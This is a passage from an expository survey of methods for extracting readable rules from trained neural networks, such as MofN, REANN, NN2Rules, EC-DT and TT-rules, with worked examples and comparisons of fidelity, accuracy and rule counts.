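| age 60 or over, education 2 or more, salary 50,000 to 100,000 | 802 | 100.0% |

Comparing the rules with the function explains the errors. The third rule, for example, is wrong about people aged 40 to 59 with education level 0, who need a salary of at least 75,000 to be in Group A. The fourth omits the lower salary limit of 25,000. Both rules look as plausible as the two perfect ones, so a reader who did not know the function would need the accuracy figures to tell them apart. C4.5 again produced more rules, twenty in all and ten for Group A, and one of them depended on the make of car. C4.5 was also faster, because training a network took longer than building a tree.

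### Hidden units with too many inputs

Step 3 is practical only if each hidden unit has few inputs left. For a unit that keeps too many, Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, adds a second, smaller problem. Suppose a hidden unit has 20 inputs and its activations form three clusters. Predicting which of the three clusters a case belongs to is itself a classification task with 20 inputs and three classes, so a new network can learn it:

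1. Label each training case with the cluster of its activation in this hidden unit.
2. Build a subnetwork with the unit's 20 inputs, a new hidden layer, and one output for each cluster.
3. Train and prune the subnetwork in the same way as the original network.
4. Extract rules from it. If one of its own hidden units still has too many inputs, split that unit too.

The rules from the subnetwork then replace those that step 3 would have produced. The process ends when every unit has few enough inputs or when a new subnetwork is no simpler than the unit it describes. Lu and colleagues report that most problems did not need splitting. The one exception they mention is a genetic classification task with 60 attributes. Setiono tried the method on molecular biology and signal processing data and reported reasonably compact rule sets with high accuracy.

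Splitting makes the rules less faithful to the network, because the subnetwork only learns to imitate the hidden unit on the training cases and its mistakes add to those of pruning and clustering. With several levels of splitting, the final rules may describe a chain of approximations.

Changing how the network is trained can also make its hidden layer easier to read. Huynh's *Improving Rule Extraction from Neural Networks by Modifying Hidden Layer Representation* adds a term to the error function that pushes the hidden activations for different cases further apart. On four public datasets, this led to fewer rules with no loss of accuracy. González and colleagues later combined a similar idea, polarisation, with pruning.

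### Rules from groups of similar weights

Clustering activations produces conjunctive rules, which express counts clumsily. An M-of-N rule such as "at least 3 of these 6 are true" takes 20 conjunctive rules with three conditions each. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, cluster the weights instead, because inputs with similar weights suit an M-of-N rule.

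Their method is called MofN, and their earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrates it with a unit Z that has seven true/false inputs. Three of the weights (for inputs A, C and F) are close to 6.1 and the other four are close to 1.1. The unit is active if the weighted sum exceeds 10.9. The method has six steps:

1. Group the weights, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Here this gives one group of three and one of four.
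2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove the groups that make no difference. The four small weights add up to 4.4 at most. With one of the large weights the sum is at most 10.5, which is too little, and two large weights give 12.2 without any help. The small group can go.
4. Retrain the biases with the weights held fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when a unit is active.
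5. Write the unit as a rule with weights: Z is true if 6.1 × (the number of true inputs among A, C and F) is more than 10.9.
6. Remove the weights where possible. Here the rule becomes "if at least 2 of {A, C, F}, then Z".

In step 3 the arithmetic often leaves the matter open. The method then sets each group to zero on every training case and keeps the group only if this switches the unit on or off for at least one of them. Step 6 can also turn one weighted rule into several. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that is active if

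```
5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z) > 10.0
```

This is the same as three rules: at least 2 of {B, C, D, E}; or at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z}; or all of X, Y and Z. If more than five rules would be needed, the method keeps the weighted form, which is as hard to read as any other oblique rule.

MofN was designed for networks built by KBANN, a program that turns an expert's approximate rules into a network with one unit for each concept. Training then corrects the weights. The units therefore have names from the start, and Towell and Shavlik assume that they keep their meaning and are always almost fully on or off. They state in the earlier paper that networks with random starting weights violate these assumptions.

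They tested the method on two tasks from molecular biology. In one, the network had to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, among 106 sequences. The expert rules alone rejected every sequence and so were right half the time. In the other, it had to find the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts that it cuts out, using 1,000 sequences. For comparison, Towell and Shavlik wrote their own version of an older approach, SUBSET, which searches for sets of weights large enough to switch a unit on:

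| | MofN | SUBSET |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on training cases, promoters | 99% | 87% |
| Fidelity on training cases, gene boundaries | 93% | 86% |
| Agreement where the network is wrong, promoters | 10% | 24% |
| Agreement where the network is wrong, gene boundaries | 31% | 38% |

On unseen promoters, the MofN rules were significantly more accurate than those of SUBSET, C4.5 and two other rule learners, and about as accurate as the network. On gene boundaries, they were about as accurate as C4.5's. MofN reduced the promoter network, which had 3,000 connections, to nine rules, some of them weighted, while SUBSET needed 322 rules.

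The last two rows of the table show that the rules reproduced few of the network's mistakes, although they matched it well overall because it was rarely wrong on its training cases. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removes some of the network's overfitting, meaning what it learned from accidents of the training data. Someone who wants to know why the network made a particular mistake will therefore often find that the rules give the right answer instead.

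Artificial problems show more clearly whether MofN finds the true rules, because their answers are known. Towell and Shavlik took two such problems, damaged the rules in various ways, and trained networks built from the damaged versions. On the first problem, MofN recovered the original rules exactly for four of the five damaged versions and added a few useless conditions for the fifth. The second problem requires exactly two of six conditions to hold. The networks failed to learn the training data for 7 of 15 damaged versions, and in those cases extraction rarely found the right rule.

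MofN changes the weights before it reads them, so its rules only approximate the network. Towell and Shavlik concede that, for a reasonably complex network, only copying a unit with all its connections can limit how the rules differ from the network. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), a paper on networks whose units correspond to logical formulas, argues that methods of this kind leave an "irreducible fidelity gap" because they only approximate a continuous model. This is a fair description of MofN but too strong as a general claim, because a finite set of rules can always describe a network with true/false inputs exactly.

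### REANN: growing the network first

*Extraction of Symbolic Rules from Artificial Neural Networks* (Kamruzzaman and Islam, 2010) describes REANN, which starts with very few hidden units, whereas NeuroRule (1995) starts with more than it needs. In the version in *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (Kamruzzaman and Hasan, 2010), the network starts with one hidden unit and gains others only while they improve its accuracy. REANN then prunes connections, clusters activations and substitutes rules much as NeuroRule does.

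The algorithm takes a case that no rule covers yet, looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates it from all cases of other classes, and marks every case that the new rule covers. It repeats these steps until every case is covered, then removes redundant rules and chooses a default class.

Its best-known example is a breast cancer dataset with 699 tumours and nine measurements, such as the thickness of a clump of cells. Kamruzzaman and Hasan trained on 350 tumours and tested on 349. Pruning left one hidden unit, three inputs and five connections, and the result was a single rule with a default, where each measurement is on a scale from 0 to 1:

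```
IF clump thickness ≤ 0.6 AND bare nuclei ≤ 0.5 AND mitosis ≤ 0.3 THEN benign
OTHERWISE malignant
```

It classified 336 of the 349 test tumours correctly, or 96.3%. Kamruzzaman and Hasan list 95.3% for C4.5. The difference is three or four tumours, which is too small to rank the methods.

This network is small enough to show a weakness of clustering. The hidden unit's activations formed three clusters, at 0.987 (238 training tumours), −0.986 (106) and 0.004 (6). Its connections to the two outputs have weights of 3.0354 and −3.0354, and the outputs have no other connections. The first cluster therefore gives outputs of about 0.95 and 0.05, a clear decision, while the third gives 0.503 and 0.497, almost a tie. Some of the six tumours in the third cluster may have had activations slightly below zero, in which case the network would have put them in the other class. Clustering gives all six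 the same class, and the final rule doesn't show that these cases were close.

REANN's other detailed results show only that its rules fit the data, so they are little evidence of how the rules would work on new cases. REANN reached 100% accuracy on an 11-case dataset about seasons and a 14-case dataset about playing golf, but the reported training and test figures both cover all the cases. For the seasons dataset, it needed four rules and a default to describe the 11 cases.

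### Re-RX: separating discrete and continuous attributes

Many datasets mix discrete attributes, such as whether an applicant owns a house, with continuous ones such as income. NeuroRule (1995) has to divide the continuous attributes into intervals before training, and the choice of intervals then limits what the rules can say. Re-RX, by Setiono, Baesens and Mues (2008), in *Recursive Neural Network Rule Extraction for Data With Mixed Attributes*, avoids this by treating the two kinds separately. It first explains the network's predictions with discrete attributes alone. Where this is not accurate enough, it refines the rule, and it uses continuous attributes only at the end, in a weighted sum. A rule for loans might look like this invented one:

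```
IF owns house AND has a permanent job THEN
    IF 0.4 × income − 0.7 × debt > 12,000  THEN approve
    OTHERWISE refuse
```

The outer line is easy to read and shows which group of applicants the rule covers. The inner line is an oblique rule and has the drawbacks of that form, but it applies only within that group and contains no discrete attributes.

A weighted sum with one threshold gives a straight boundary, so Re-RX can lose accuracy if the network's boundary between the classes is curved or has several parts. In Function 2, for example, someone aged 50 is in Group A only if their salary is between 75,000 and 125,000, and a single threshold cannot mark both ends of that range.

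### RxREN: value ranges instead of hidden units

RxREN, which Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar published in 2011, extracts rules without using the hidden units. It removes one input at a time, counts how many cases the network gets wrong, and discards the inputs whose removal causes few errors. For each remaining input, it takes the cases that the network misclassifies without that input and finds the input's lowest and highest values within each class. Suppose that without the age input the network misclassifies some members of Group A, and that these people are between 22 and 38 years old. The rule for Group A then receives the condition "age from 22 to 38". RxREN combines the ranges for each class into one rule, then removes conditions or adjusts the ranges if this makes the rules more accurate.

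The result is very short, but the method has two limits. Each end of a range comes from a single case, so one unusual person can widen it. One range per attribute also cannot describe a class made up of separate regions. Group A of Function 2 contains people of every age and salaries from 25,000 to 125,000, so a rule with one age range and one salary range would also cover many members of Group B.

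The developers of these methods ran most of the tests described so far, between 1991 and 2011, usually on a few small datasets. In *CORTEX*, Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025) compared RxREN with five other extractors, including their own tree-based method of the same name, on eight public datasets. For each dataset, they trained networks with one and with two hidden layers, and they repeated the whole experiment 100 times.

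RxREN produced few rules, and on the credit dataset it had the fewest of all, ahead of CORTEX with an average of 12. But its rules left some cases uncovered, whereas the four tree-based methods covered every case, because each case in a tree follows some path to a leaf. The tree-based methods also had the highest accuracy and fidelity on all the datasets. This fits the weakness of single ranges, although the comparison may favour trees somewhat. Kopanja and colleagues built the extractors from the networks' test data, and if they also scored them on those cases, a detailed tree would benefit most from the overlap.

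Their comparison does not include NeuroRule (1995), MofN, REANN or Re-RX. It is therefore evidence against the short rules of RxREN, but it does not show how well rules read from hidden activations or weights would do against modern trees on the same networks.

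## Can rules reproduce a network exactly?

The methods in the previous section lose information because they replace hidden activations with cluster averages, or weights with group averages. Exact extraction avoids this loss and produces rules that return the network's class for every possible input, not only those in a test set. The rules must be sound, meaning each one is true of the network wherever its conditions hold, and complete, meaning together they cover every input. A default class can complete a rule set if the network assigns that class to all the remaining inputs.

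Exact rules always exist if the inputs are discrete, because each combination of input values can have its own rule. But ten attributes with four values each already have 1,048,576 combinations, so the difficulty is finding a much shorter list of rules without trying them all. Continuous inputs have infinitely many values and need a different kind of rule. In both cases, rules from a pruned network are exact only for the pruned network.

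### NN2Rules: one weighted sum per region

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, extract exact rules from networks whose hidden units use the rectified linear function, or ReLU:

```
ReLU(z) = z if z > 0, and 0 otherwise
```

Older decompositional methods assumed that hidden units are almost fully on or almost fully off. This assumption doesn't suit ReLU units, which can output any positive value when they are on. But a ReLU unit's output equals its weighted sum when it is on and 0 when it is off, so in any region of the input space where the same units stay on, the output unit receives a single weighted sum of the inputs. NN2Rules describes each region with a rule and records the weighted sum that applies there.

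Lal and Mithal illustrate this with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe. The tomato is red or yellow, and small, medium or big. Each of these five values has its own input, which is 1 if the value applies and 0 otherwise:

```
n₁ = ReLU(4·red + 1·yellow + 1·small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)
n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)
output = σ(n₁ + n₂ − 1)
```

The network predicts "ripe" if the output is at least 0.5, which happens when n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least 0. There are only six kinds of tomato:

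| Tomato | Sum in n₁ | n₁ | Sum in n₂ | n₂ | n₁ + n₂ − 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, small | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | unripe |
| Red, medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ripe |
| Red, big | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ripe |
| Yellow, small | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | unripe |
| Yellow, medium | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | unripe |
| Yellow, big | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | unripe |

NN2Rules reaches the same result without going through every case:

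1. Within each attribute, subtract the smallest weight from all the weights and add it to the constant. Every tomato has exactly one colour and one size, so the sum stays the same. The first unit becomes ReLU(3·red + medium + big − 3) and the second becomes ReLU(red + medium + big − 1).
2. Find the conditions that switch each unit on or off, adding one attribute at a time. If the tomato is yellow, the sum in n₁ is at most −2 whatever the size, so "yellow" is enough to switch the unit off. If it is red, the size decides. The unit is on for red medium and red big tomatoes and off for red small ones. The same four rules describe n₂.
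3. Combine the rules of the two units and add up their weighted sums. For red medium tomatoes both units are on, and the sum in the output unit is 4·red + 2·medium + 2·big − 5. For yellow tomatoes both are off, and the sum is −1.
4. Check the sign of this sum in each region, and divide the region further if the sign varies. For red medium tomatoes, the sum is 4 + 2 − 5 = 1.

The rules are:

```
IF red AND medium   THEN ripe
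IF red AND big      THEN ripe
OTHERWISE unripe
```

If there are more hidden layers, NN2Rules repeats steps 2 and 3 for each of them.

Step 3 could be very slow, because six units with 100 rules each allow a trillion (100⁶) combinations. NN2Rules avoids this by making every rule test the attributes in the same order. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other. For example, "red" and "red, small" combine into "red, small", but "yellow" and "red, small" contradict each other. If the lists of rules are sorted alphabetically, a single pass through them finds all the compatible pairs.

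The fixed order also makes the rules longer and more numerous. If a network classified every big tomato as ripe, one condition on size would describe this, but NN2Rules has to start with the colour, so it would need one rule for big red tomatoes and another for big yellow ones. Lal and Mithal call this fragmentation and leave it for future work.

The guarantee holds for ReLU hidden units and categorical inputs. The logistic function in the output unit doesn't affect this, because its output is above 0.5 exactly when its input is above 0. NN2Rules also accepts logistic hidden units, but it treats them as either on or off, so the rules are then only approximate. Numeric attributes have to be divided into intervals before training, as in NeuroRule (1995).

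### How long an exact list is

Lal and Mithal tested NN2Rules on four public datasets, using networks with six units in the first hidden layer and three in the second. Adult is about whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Contraception comes from a 1987 survey of women in Indonesia, Nursery is about admission to a nursery school, and Cars is about whether a car is acceptable to a buyer. They also made a short list for each dataset, which keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training case. The lists contain rules for the positive class only:

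| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules in the full list | Rules in the short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 |

For comparison, they trained a decision tree on the true labels and another on the network's predictions. They call the second tree TREPAN, but it is a simplified version that uses only the training cases and doesn't query the network about new ones. Fidelity on the test cases was:

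| Dataset | Decision tree | Simplified TREPAN | Short list | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 94.1% | 94.9% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Contraception | 82.0% | 93.6% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Nursery | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Cars | 93.1% | 95.1% | 94.5% | 100% |

The full rule lists match the network on every input, so they have the same accuracy, from 64.7% on Contraception to 98.8% on Nursery. But the list for Adult has 12,802 rules, too many for anyone to read. That is about seven times the number of distinct positive cases in the training data, 1,793. A list of those cases would not show what the network does with other people, but the comparison shows how little the exact rules condense the network's behavior.

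The short list for Adult has 96% fewer rules and still agrees with the network on 99.2% of the test cases. Lal and Mithal conclude that one can safely shorten the lists. Their own figures for the cases that the network got wrong are less reassuring:

| Dataset | Decision tree | Simplified TREPAN | Short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.4% | 85.5% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 79.8% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
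| Nursery | 87.5% | 87.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 46.2% | 38.5% | 53.8% |

On Nursery, leaving out 38 of the 280 rules made the list miss almost half of the network's errors, and both trees did much better. The omitted rules cover inputs that never occurred in training, where one would expect a network to go wrong. On Cars, the three percentages correspond to 6, 5 and 7 cases out of 13, so the differences mean little. Someone looking for the causes of a network's mistakes should keep the full list and let a computer search it.

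### Proving one rule at a time

A rule can be exact even if the whole set is not complete. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, proves individual rules about networks with continuous inputs and logistic units. His method, validity interval analysis, assumes that a rule is false and looks for a contradiction:

1. Restrict the inputs to the ranges in the rule's conditions, and restrict the output to values that would mean a different class.
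2. Work forwards through the network. From the ranges of the units in one layer, compute the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer can have, and narrow its range accordingly.
3. Work backwards in the same way, using the ranges of each layer to narrow those of the layer before it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If a range becomes empty, no input can meet the conditions and receive a different class, so the rule is true.

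In Craven's network from the first section, for example, the sum is at least 1 whenever x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false. The network predicts "not y" only when the sum is at most 0, so the rule for y holds. In a network with hidden layers, Thrun finds the lowest and highest values by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising or minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints.

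To find rules, Thrun starts from a single case, for which the rule is trivially true, and widens the ranges step by step as long as the proof succeeds. He applied this to a network with five hidden units that had learned to calculate the position of a robot arm from the angles of its five joints. Some combinations of angles would drive the arm into the table it stands on, and the rules had to separate these from the safe ones. One of them was:

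```
IF joint 2 ≤ 90.5° AND joint 3 ≤ 27.3° THEN safe
```

The rule began with ten limits, two for each joint, and the method removed eight of them. It covers 17.1% of all joint positions. Most rules covered far less:

| Number of rules | Share of joint positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Each rule describes a box with straight sides, but the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved. The boxes must therefore get smaller near the boundary, and no finite number of them fills the space completely. The uncovered positions are the ones where an operator would most want an answer, because the arm is close to the table.

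Validity interval analysis can also fail to prove a true rule, because it handles each layer of weights separately. Suppose one hidden unit always has the value x and another has the value 1 − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. Their sum is always 1, but their ranges alone would allow any sum from 0 to 2. The method may then include outputs that the network can never produce. Since its only error is to include too many outputs, any rule it proves is certain.

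Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, also put soundness first. They partially order the possible inputs so that their algorithm can skip part of the search. For a class of networks that they call regular, they prove that the extracted rules are sound and complete. Other networks always contain regular parts, so the algorithm extracts rules from these parts and combines them so that the result stays sound, though the completeness proof doesn't cover these networks. In tests on standard examples and practical problems, the rules reached very high fidelity.

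### Exact trees for continuous inputs

Thrun's boxes cannot follow a slanted or curved boundary exactly, but oblique rules can follow a ReLU network's boundary because it consists of straight pieces. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) converts such a network into a decision tree called EC-DT. The tree tests whether each hidden unit's sum is above zero, one unit at a time. For a unit in the first layer, this is a condition on a weighted sum of the inputs. Once the tree has determined which of these units are on, the sum of each unit in the second layer is also a weighted sum of the inputs, so the tree can continue in the same way. At the end of each path, a single formula gives the output. The algorithm removes paths whose conditions contradict each other.

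Nguyen and colleagues tested EC-DT on 20 problems, using networks with two hidden layers of five units each. It matched the network on every test case. They compared it with C5, a successor to C4.5, which learned a tree from the network's predictions and tests one input at a time. Five of the problems show the range of results, averaged over many networks:

| Problem | Fidelity of C5 | Rules, C5 | Conditions per rule, C5 | Rules, EC-DT | Conditions per rule, EC-DT |
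|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 94.5% | 5 | 1.7 | 27 | 10 |
| Balance | 84.6% | 19 | 2.9 | 20 | 10 |
| Skin | 91.9% | 48 | 2.6 | 29 | 11 |
| HIGGS | 84.9% | 86 | 6.7 | 110 | 11 |
| Sheepdog, driving | 92.7% | 1,098 | 5.3 | 282 | 9 |

In the last problem, a simulated sheepdog has to drive a flock towards a target. The exact tree had fewer rules than the approximate one on both this problem and Skin, because C5 needs many small steps to approximate a slanted boundary. The counts may be somewhat too low, because Nguyen and colleagues pruned the trees after building them and measured fidelity on a sample of cases. A tree that matches the network on every possible input could need more rules.

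The number of rules also hides how hard each one is to read. The Skin problem is to decide from a pixel's red, green and blue values whether it shows human skin. One of the C5 rules is:

```
IF blue > 92 AND green ≤ 157 AND red > 231 THEN skin
```

The corresponding EC-DT rule has eleven conditions, of which these are the first two:

```
−0.47·blue + 1.51·green + 0.04·red > −5.23
 0.28·blue + 0.35·green − 0.47·red > −4.00
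```

With three inputs, one can at least draw the region that such a rule describes, as Nguyen and colleagues do on a colour map. This isn't possible with the 13 measurements in the Wine data.

EC-DT also quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. Each additional hidden unit can double the number of on/off patterns, so 10 units allow 1,024 patterns and 30 units allow more than a billion. On HIGGS, a large particle physics dataset, the conversion took 1.94 seconds for 10 hidden units, 34 minutes for 20 and almost 24 days for 30. Every ten additional units multiplied the time by about 1,000, consistent with the number of patterns doubling for each unit. Extracting the rule for a single case is much faster. Running the network on the case shows which units are on, and writing out the conditions then took 0.0035 seconds on average.

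Extended C-Net, from the same paper, is a compromise for cases where the full conversion takes too long. It trains a C5 tree on the activations of the last hidden layer and translates the tree's thresholds back into conditions on the inputs. On the Balance dataset, it produced 9 rules with 97.5% fidelity, compared with 19 rules and 84.6% for C5 alone.

### The difficulty of checking a rule

A single input that meets a rule's conditions but receives a different class from the network refutes the rule, so confirming the rule requires showing that no such input exists. Problems in which a single counterexample proves the answer is "no", and is quick to check, belong to a class called co-NP, and the hardest of them are co-NP-complete. No known algorithm solves co-NP-complete problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

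Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that checking extracted rules is co-NP-complete for two kinds of feedforward network:

- ReLU networks with real-valued inputs and rational weights.
- Boolean networks, in which all inputs are 0 or 1, every unit is a simple on/off switch, and all weights and biases are −1, 0 or 1.

For both kinds of network, the result covers propositional rules, M-of-N rules, and monotonicity rules, which state that the output never falls when certain inputs rise. For ReLU networks, it also covers oblique rules.

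The proof for ReLU networks starts with a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", all of which must be true together. Wurm turns this formula into a network whose output can reach 1 if some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause, and otherwise always stays below 1. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. A fast method for checking rules would thus quickly decide whether any given formula can be satisfied, which is one of the best-known hard problems in computer science. Because the rule is so simple, the difficulty must come from the network.

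For propositional rules about Boolean networks, the proof shows that a rule can be hard to check when its condition may combine AND, OR and NOT in any way, as Wurm's definition allows. The proof takes any network, uses the formula as the rule's condition, and adds a conclusion that is never true. The rule then holds only if no input satisfies the formula, so the difficulty comes entirely from the condition. The proof does not show that a short rule with a few conditions joined by AND is hard to check in a Boolean network.

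These results concern the worst case and how the effort grows with network size. A network with ten hidden units need not be hard to analyse, and EC-DT took only two seconds. The results also don't cover logistic or tanh units, which Thrun's robot-arm network and NeuroRule (1995) use. Thrun's method verified extracted rules three decades before Wurm wrote that he knew of no earlier attempt to do so. The method relies on linear programs that a computer can solve quickly, but it leaves some true rules unproven as a result.

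Wurm also considers whole sets of rules. A set is consistent if some network could obey all the rules at once, and exhaustive if the rules allow only one output for each input. For propositional rules, deciding either question is co-NP-hard, or at least as hard as the co-NP-complete problems. He also shows that if a finite set of propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules determines a ReLU network's numerical output at every input, the network must compute a constant. These rules only restrict the output to a range, so wherever the output varies, one can change it slightly without breaking any rule. This limit does not apply to networks that output classes, because there are only finitely many classes, or to EC-DT, because its rules end in a formula that contains the inputs.

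### Networks made of small truth tables

Pruning reduces the number of inputs per unit after training, but a network can also be designed with few inputs per unit from the start. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues build a network from units that have at most nine binary inputs and a binary output. Each unit can contain a small network with any weights. Its inputs have at most 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so a computer can try them all and record the complete truth table. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method from circuit design, then turns the table into a short logical formula.

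In their example, a unit has four inputs and is on only if the first three are 0 and the fourth is 1. The network applies the same unit to different groups of attributes, and each group gives a rule:

```
NOT male AND NOT university AND NOT married AND born in US
NOT university AND NOT married AND NOT born in US AND born in UK
```

In the second rule, "NOT born in US" is unnecessary, because nobody is born in both countries. The TT-rules method marks impossible combinations as "don't care", so the algorithm can drop the condition. The rules still match the network on every input that can occur. The model adds up the weights of the rules that hold for each class and predicts the class with the higher total.

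A further step removes units whose outputs are almost the same as another unit's, or almost the opposite. This makes the rules shorter, but they no longer reproduce the network exactly. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 84.2% on Adult and from 57.4% to 56.5% on Diabetes, a dataset of hospital patients. It stayed at 66.4% on Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants. With both simplifications, the combined size of the rules, which Benamira and colleagues call complexity, fell by 26% on Adult, 32% on Diabetes and 55% on Compas.

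They compared a large and a small version with other rule-based models on Compas, Adult and HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans. The generalised linear rule model in the table learns weighted rules directly from the data, without a neural network:

| Model | Compas: accuracy / rules / complexity | Adult: accuracy / rules / complexity | HELOC: accuracy / rules / complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
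| TT-rules, large | 68.7% / 42 / 4,893 | 85.1% / 288 / 22,896 | 73.3% / 807 / 103,763 |
| TT-rules, small | 66.4% / 13 / 155 | 84.2% / 130 / 673 | 72.7% / 82 / 574 |
| Generalised linear rule model | 68.5% / 16 / 20 | 85.2% / 16 / 23 | 73.2% / 104 / 104 |
| Decision tree | 67.3% / 78 / 12,090 | 83.7% / 398 / 316,410 | 70.9% / 70 / 9,522 |

Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the generalised linear rule model was about as accurate as the large version of TT-rules and far simpler on all three datasets. They point out that the linear rule model doesn't handle more than two classes and failed on genetic data with more than 20,000 features. TT-rules did produce a model for a cancer dataset of this kind, with 9,472 rules and an accuracy of 83.48%, but a plain linear model reached 83.33%.

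Readable rules were useful in a very small model for the Adult dataset. One rule lowered the score of anyone born in Peru, Mexico or Nicaragua, and Benamira and colleagues warn that the model would therefore work badly in South America. They also changed some rules by hand and added a new one, which raised the accuracy from 83.6% to 84.6%. The edited rules no longer describe the network, but this does not matter if they are used in its place.

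In TT-rules, the order of the attributes determines which of them a unit sees together. Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026), in *TT-SPARSE*, let each unit learn which k inputs to use. The obvious way is to give every input a score and keep the k highest, but training works by small adjustments, and a small change in a score usually doesn't change the selection at all. TT-Sparse therefore uses the strict selection to make predictions and a gradual one to adjust the scores:

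```
share of input i = σ(sᵢ/τ + c)
```

Here sᵢ is the score, τ controls how gradual the selection is, and the algorithm chooses c so that the shares add up to k. For three inputs with scores 2, 1 and 0, k = 1 and τ = 1, the shares are about 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14. Training can therefore still raise the score of an input that just missed the selection, so that it is selected later. After training, TT-Sparse prunes the weakest connections, lists all 2ᵏ input combinations for each unit and converts them into formulas. Pruning causes no mismatch here, because the pruned network is the model people use.

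The final prediction is the sum of the weights of the rules that hold and of individual inputs. On a heart disease dataset, one model had a total complexity of 15 and an AUC of 91%. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Soegeng and colleagues report that, across 28 datasets, their models balanced performance and complexity better than other rule-based models did. They disclose that they all belong to a company that sells products based on TT-Sparse, so an independent test would be valuable.

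They also say that a truth-table unit can represent any Boolean function of its inputs, but their formula for the unit does not support this. The formula compares one weighted sum with a threshold, so a single unit cannot represent "exactly one of a and b", for example. Several units together can, but the reader then has to combine their rules and weights.

### Units that compute logic

Truth tables need inputs that are either 0 or 1. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* describes units that compute logical formulas even for values in between. It uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1:

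```
NOT x    = 1 − x
x AND y  = max(0, x + y − 1)
x OR y   = min(1, x + y)
```

Each unit adds its weighted inputs and a bias, then limits the result to between 0 and 1. If a unit has two inputs with weights of 1, a bias of −1 makes it compute AND, and a bias of 0 makes it compute OR. For example, inputs of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.5 for AND and 1 for OR. A weight of −1 negates an input. More generally, a unit with p weights of 1 and n weights of −1 computes AND if its bias is 1 − p and OR if its bias is n.

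Not every unit with whole-number weights fits this pattern. With three weights of 1, the bias must be −2 for AND or 0 for OR. With a bias of −1 and true/false inputs, the unit is fully on if at least two of the three inputs are true, which is neither AND nor OR. In such cases, the method splits the unit into smaller ones and looks for the formula whose outputs are closest, so the result may be only approximate.

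Ordinary training also rarely produces weights of exactly −1, 0 or 1. The paper compares three ways of forcing weights to these values, on six public datasets with ten runs each. The most reliable method rounds the weights whenever the network makes a prediction but adjusts unrounded copies during training. It reached whole numbers in every run and had the best overall accuracy. The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which takes larger and better-chosen steps, worked quickly on small, structured problems but can fail to reach whole-number weights on others. The third method, which penalises weights that are not whole numbers, failed on datasets where many features matter. On heart disease data, however, it identified the number of narrowed blood vessels as the strongest predictor in every run.

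On MONK-3, an artificial problem about robots with different body shapes and jacket colours, the network gave this formula:

```
NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)
```

It classified 97.2% of the cases correctly. The formula is exact in the sense that it computes what the network computes, including the mistakes.

Deeper networks have more units that could fail to fit the pattern. The paper therefore adds shortcuts that carry one layer's values past the next layer and add them to that layer's output. The unit that adds them has two inputs with weights of 1, so it always computes AND if its bias is −1 and OR if its bias is 0. This guarantee applies only to the units where a shortcut ends. The layers in between still need suitable weights, or part of the formula remains an approximation.

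### Designing for rules or extracting them

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, where possible, people should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Soegeng and colleagues cite this as a reason for their design, and *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* adds that an approximate explanation can be systematically wrong without anyone noticing. If networks designed to be interpretable are accurate enough, it seems pointless to train an ordinary network and extract rules from it.

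NN2Rules and EC-DT avoid the objection to approximation because they reproduce the network exactly, at least for the small ReLU networks they can handle. However, their output is long, and using a specially designed network does not necessarily solve this problem. The large version of TT-rules for HELOC has 807 rules, and a reader has to add up the weights of all those that apply to find the decision. For someone free to choose a new model, learning rules directly from the data is also worth considering, since the generalised linear rule model did as well on three datasets with much less complexity.

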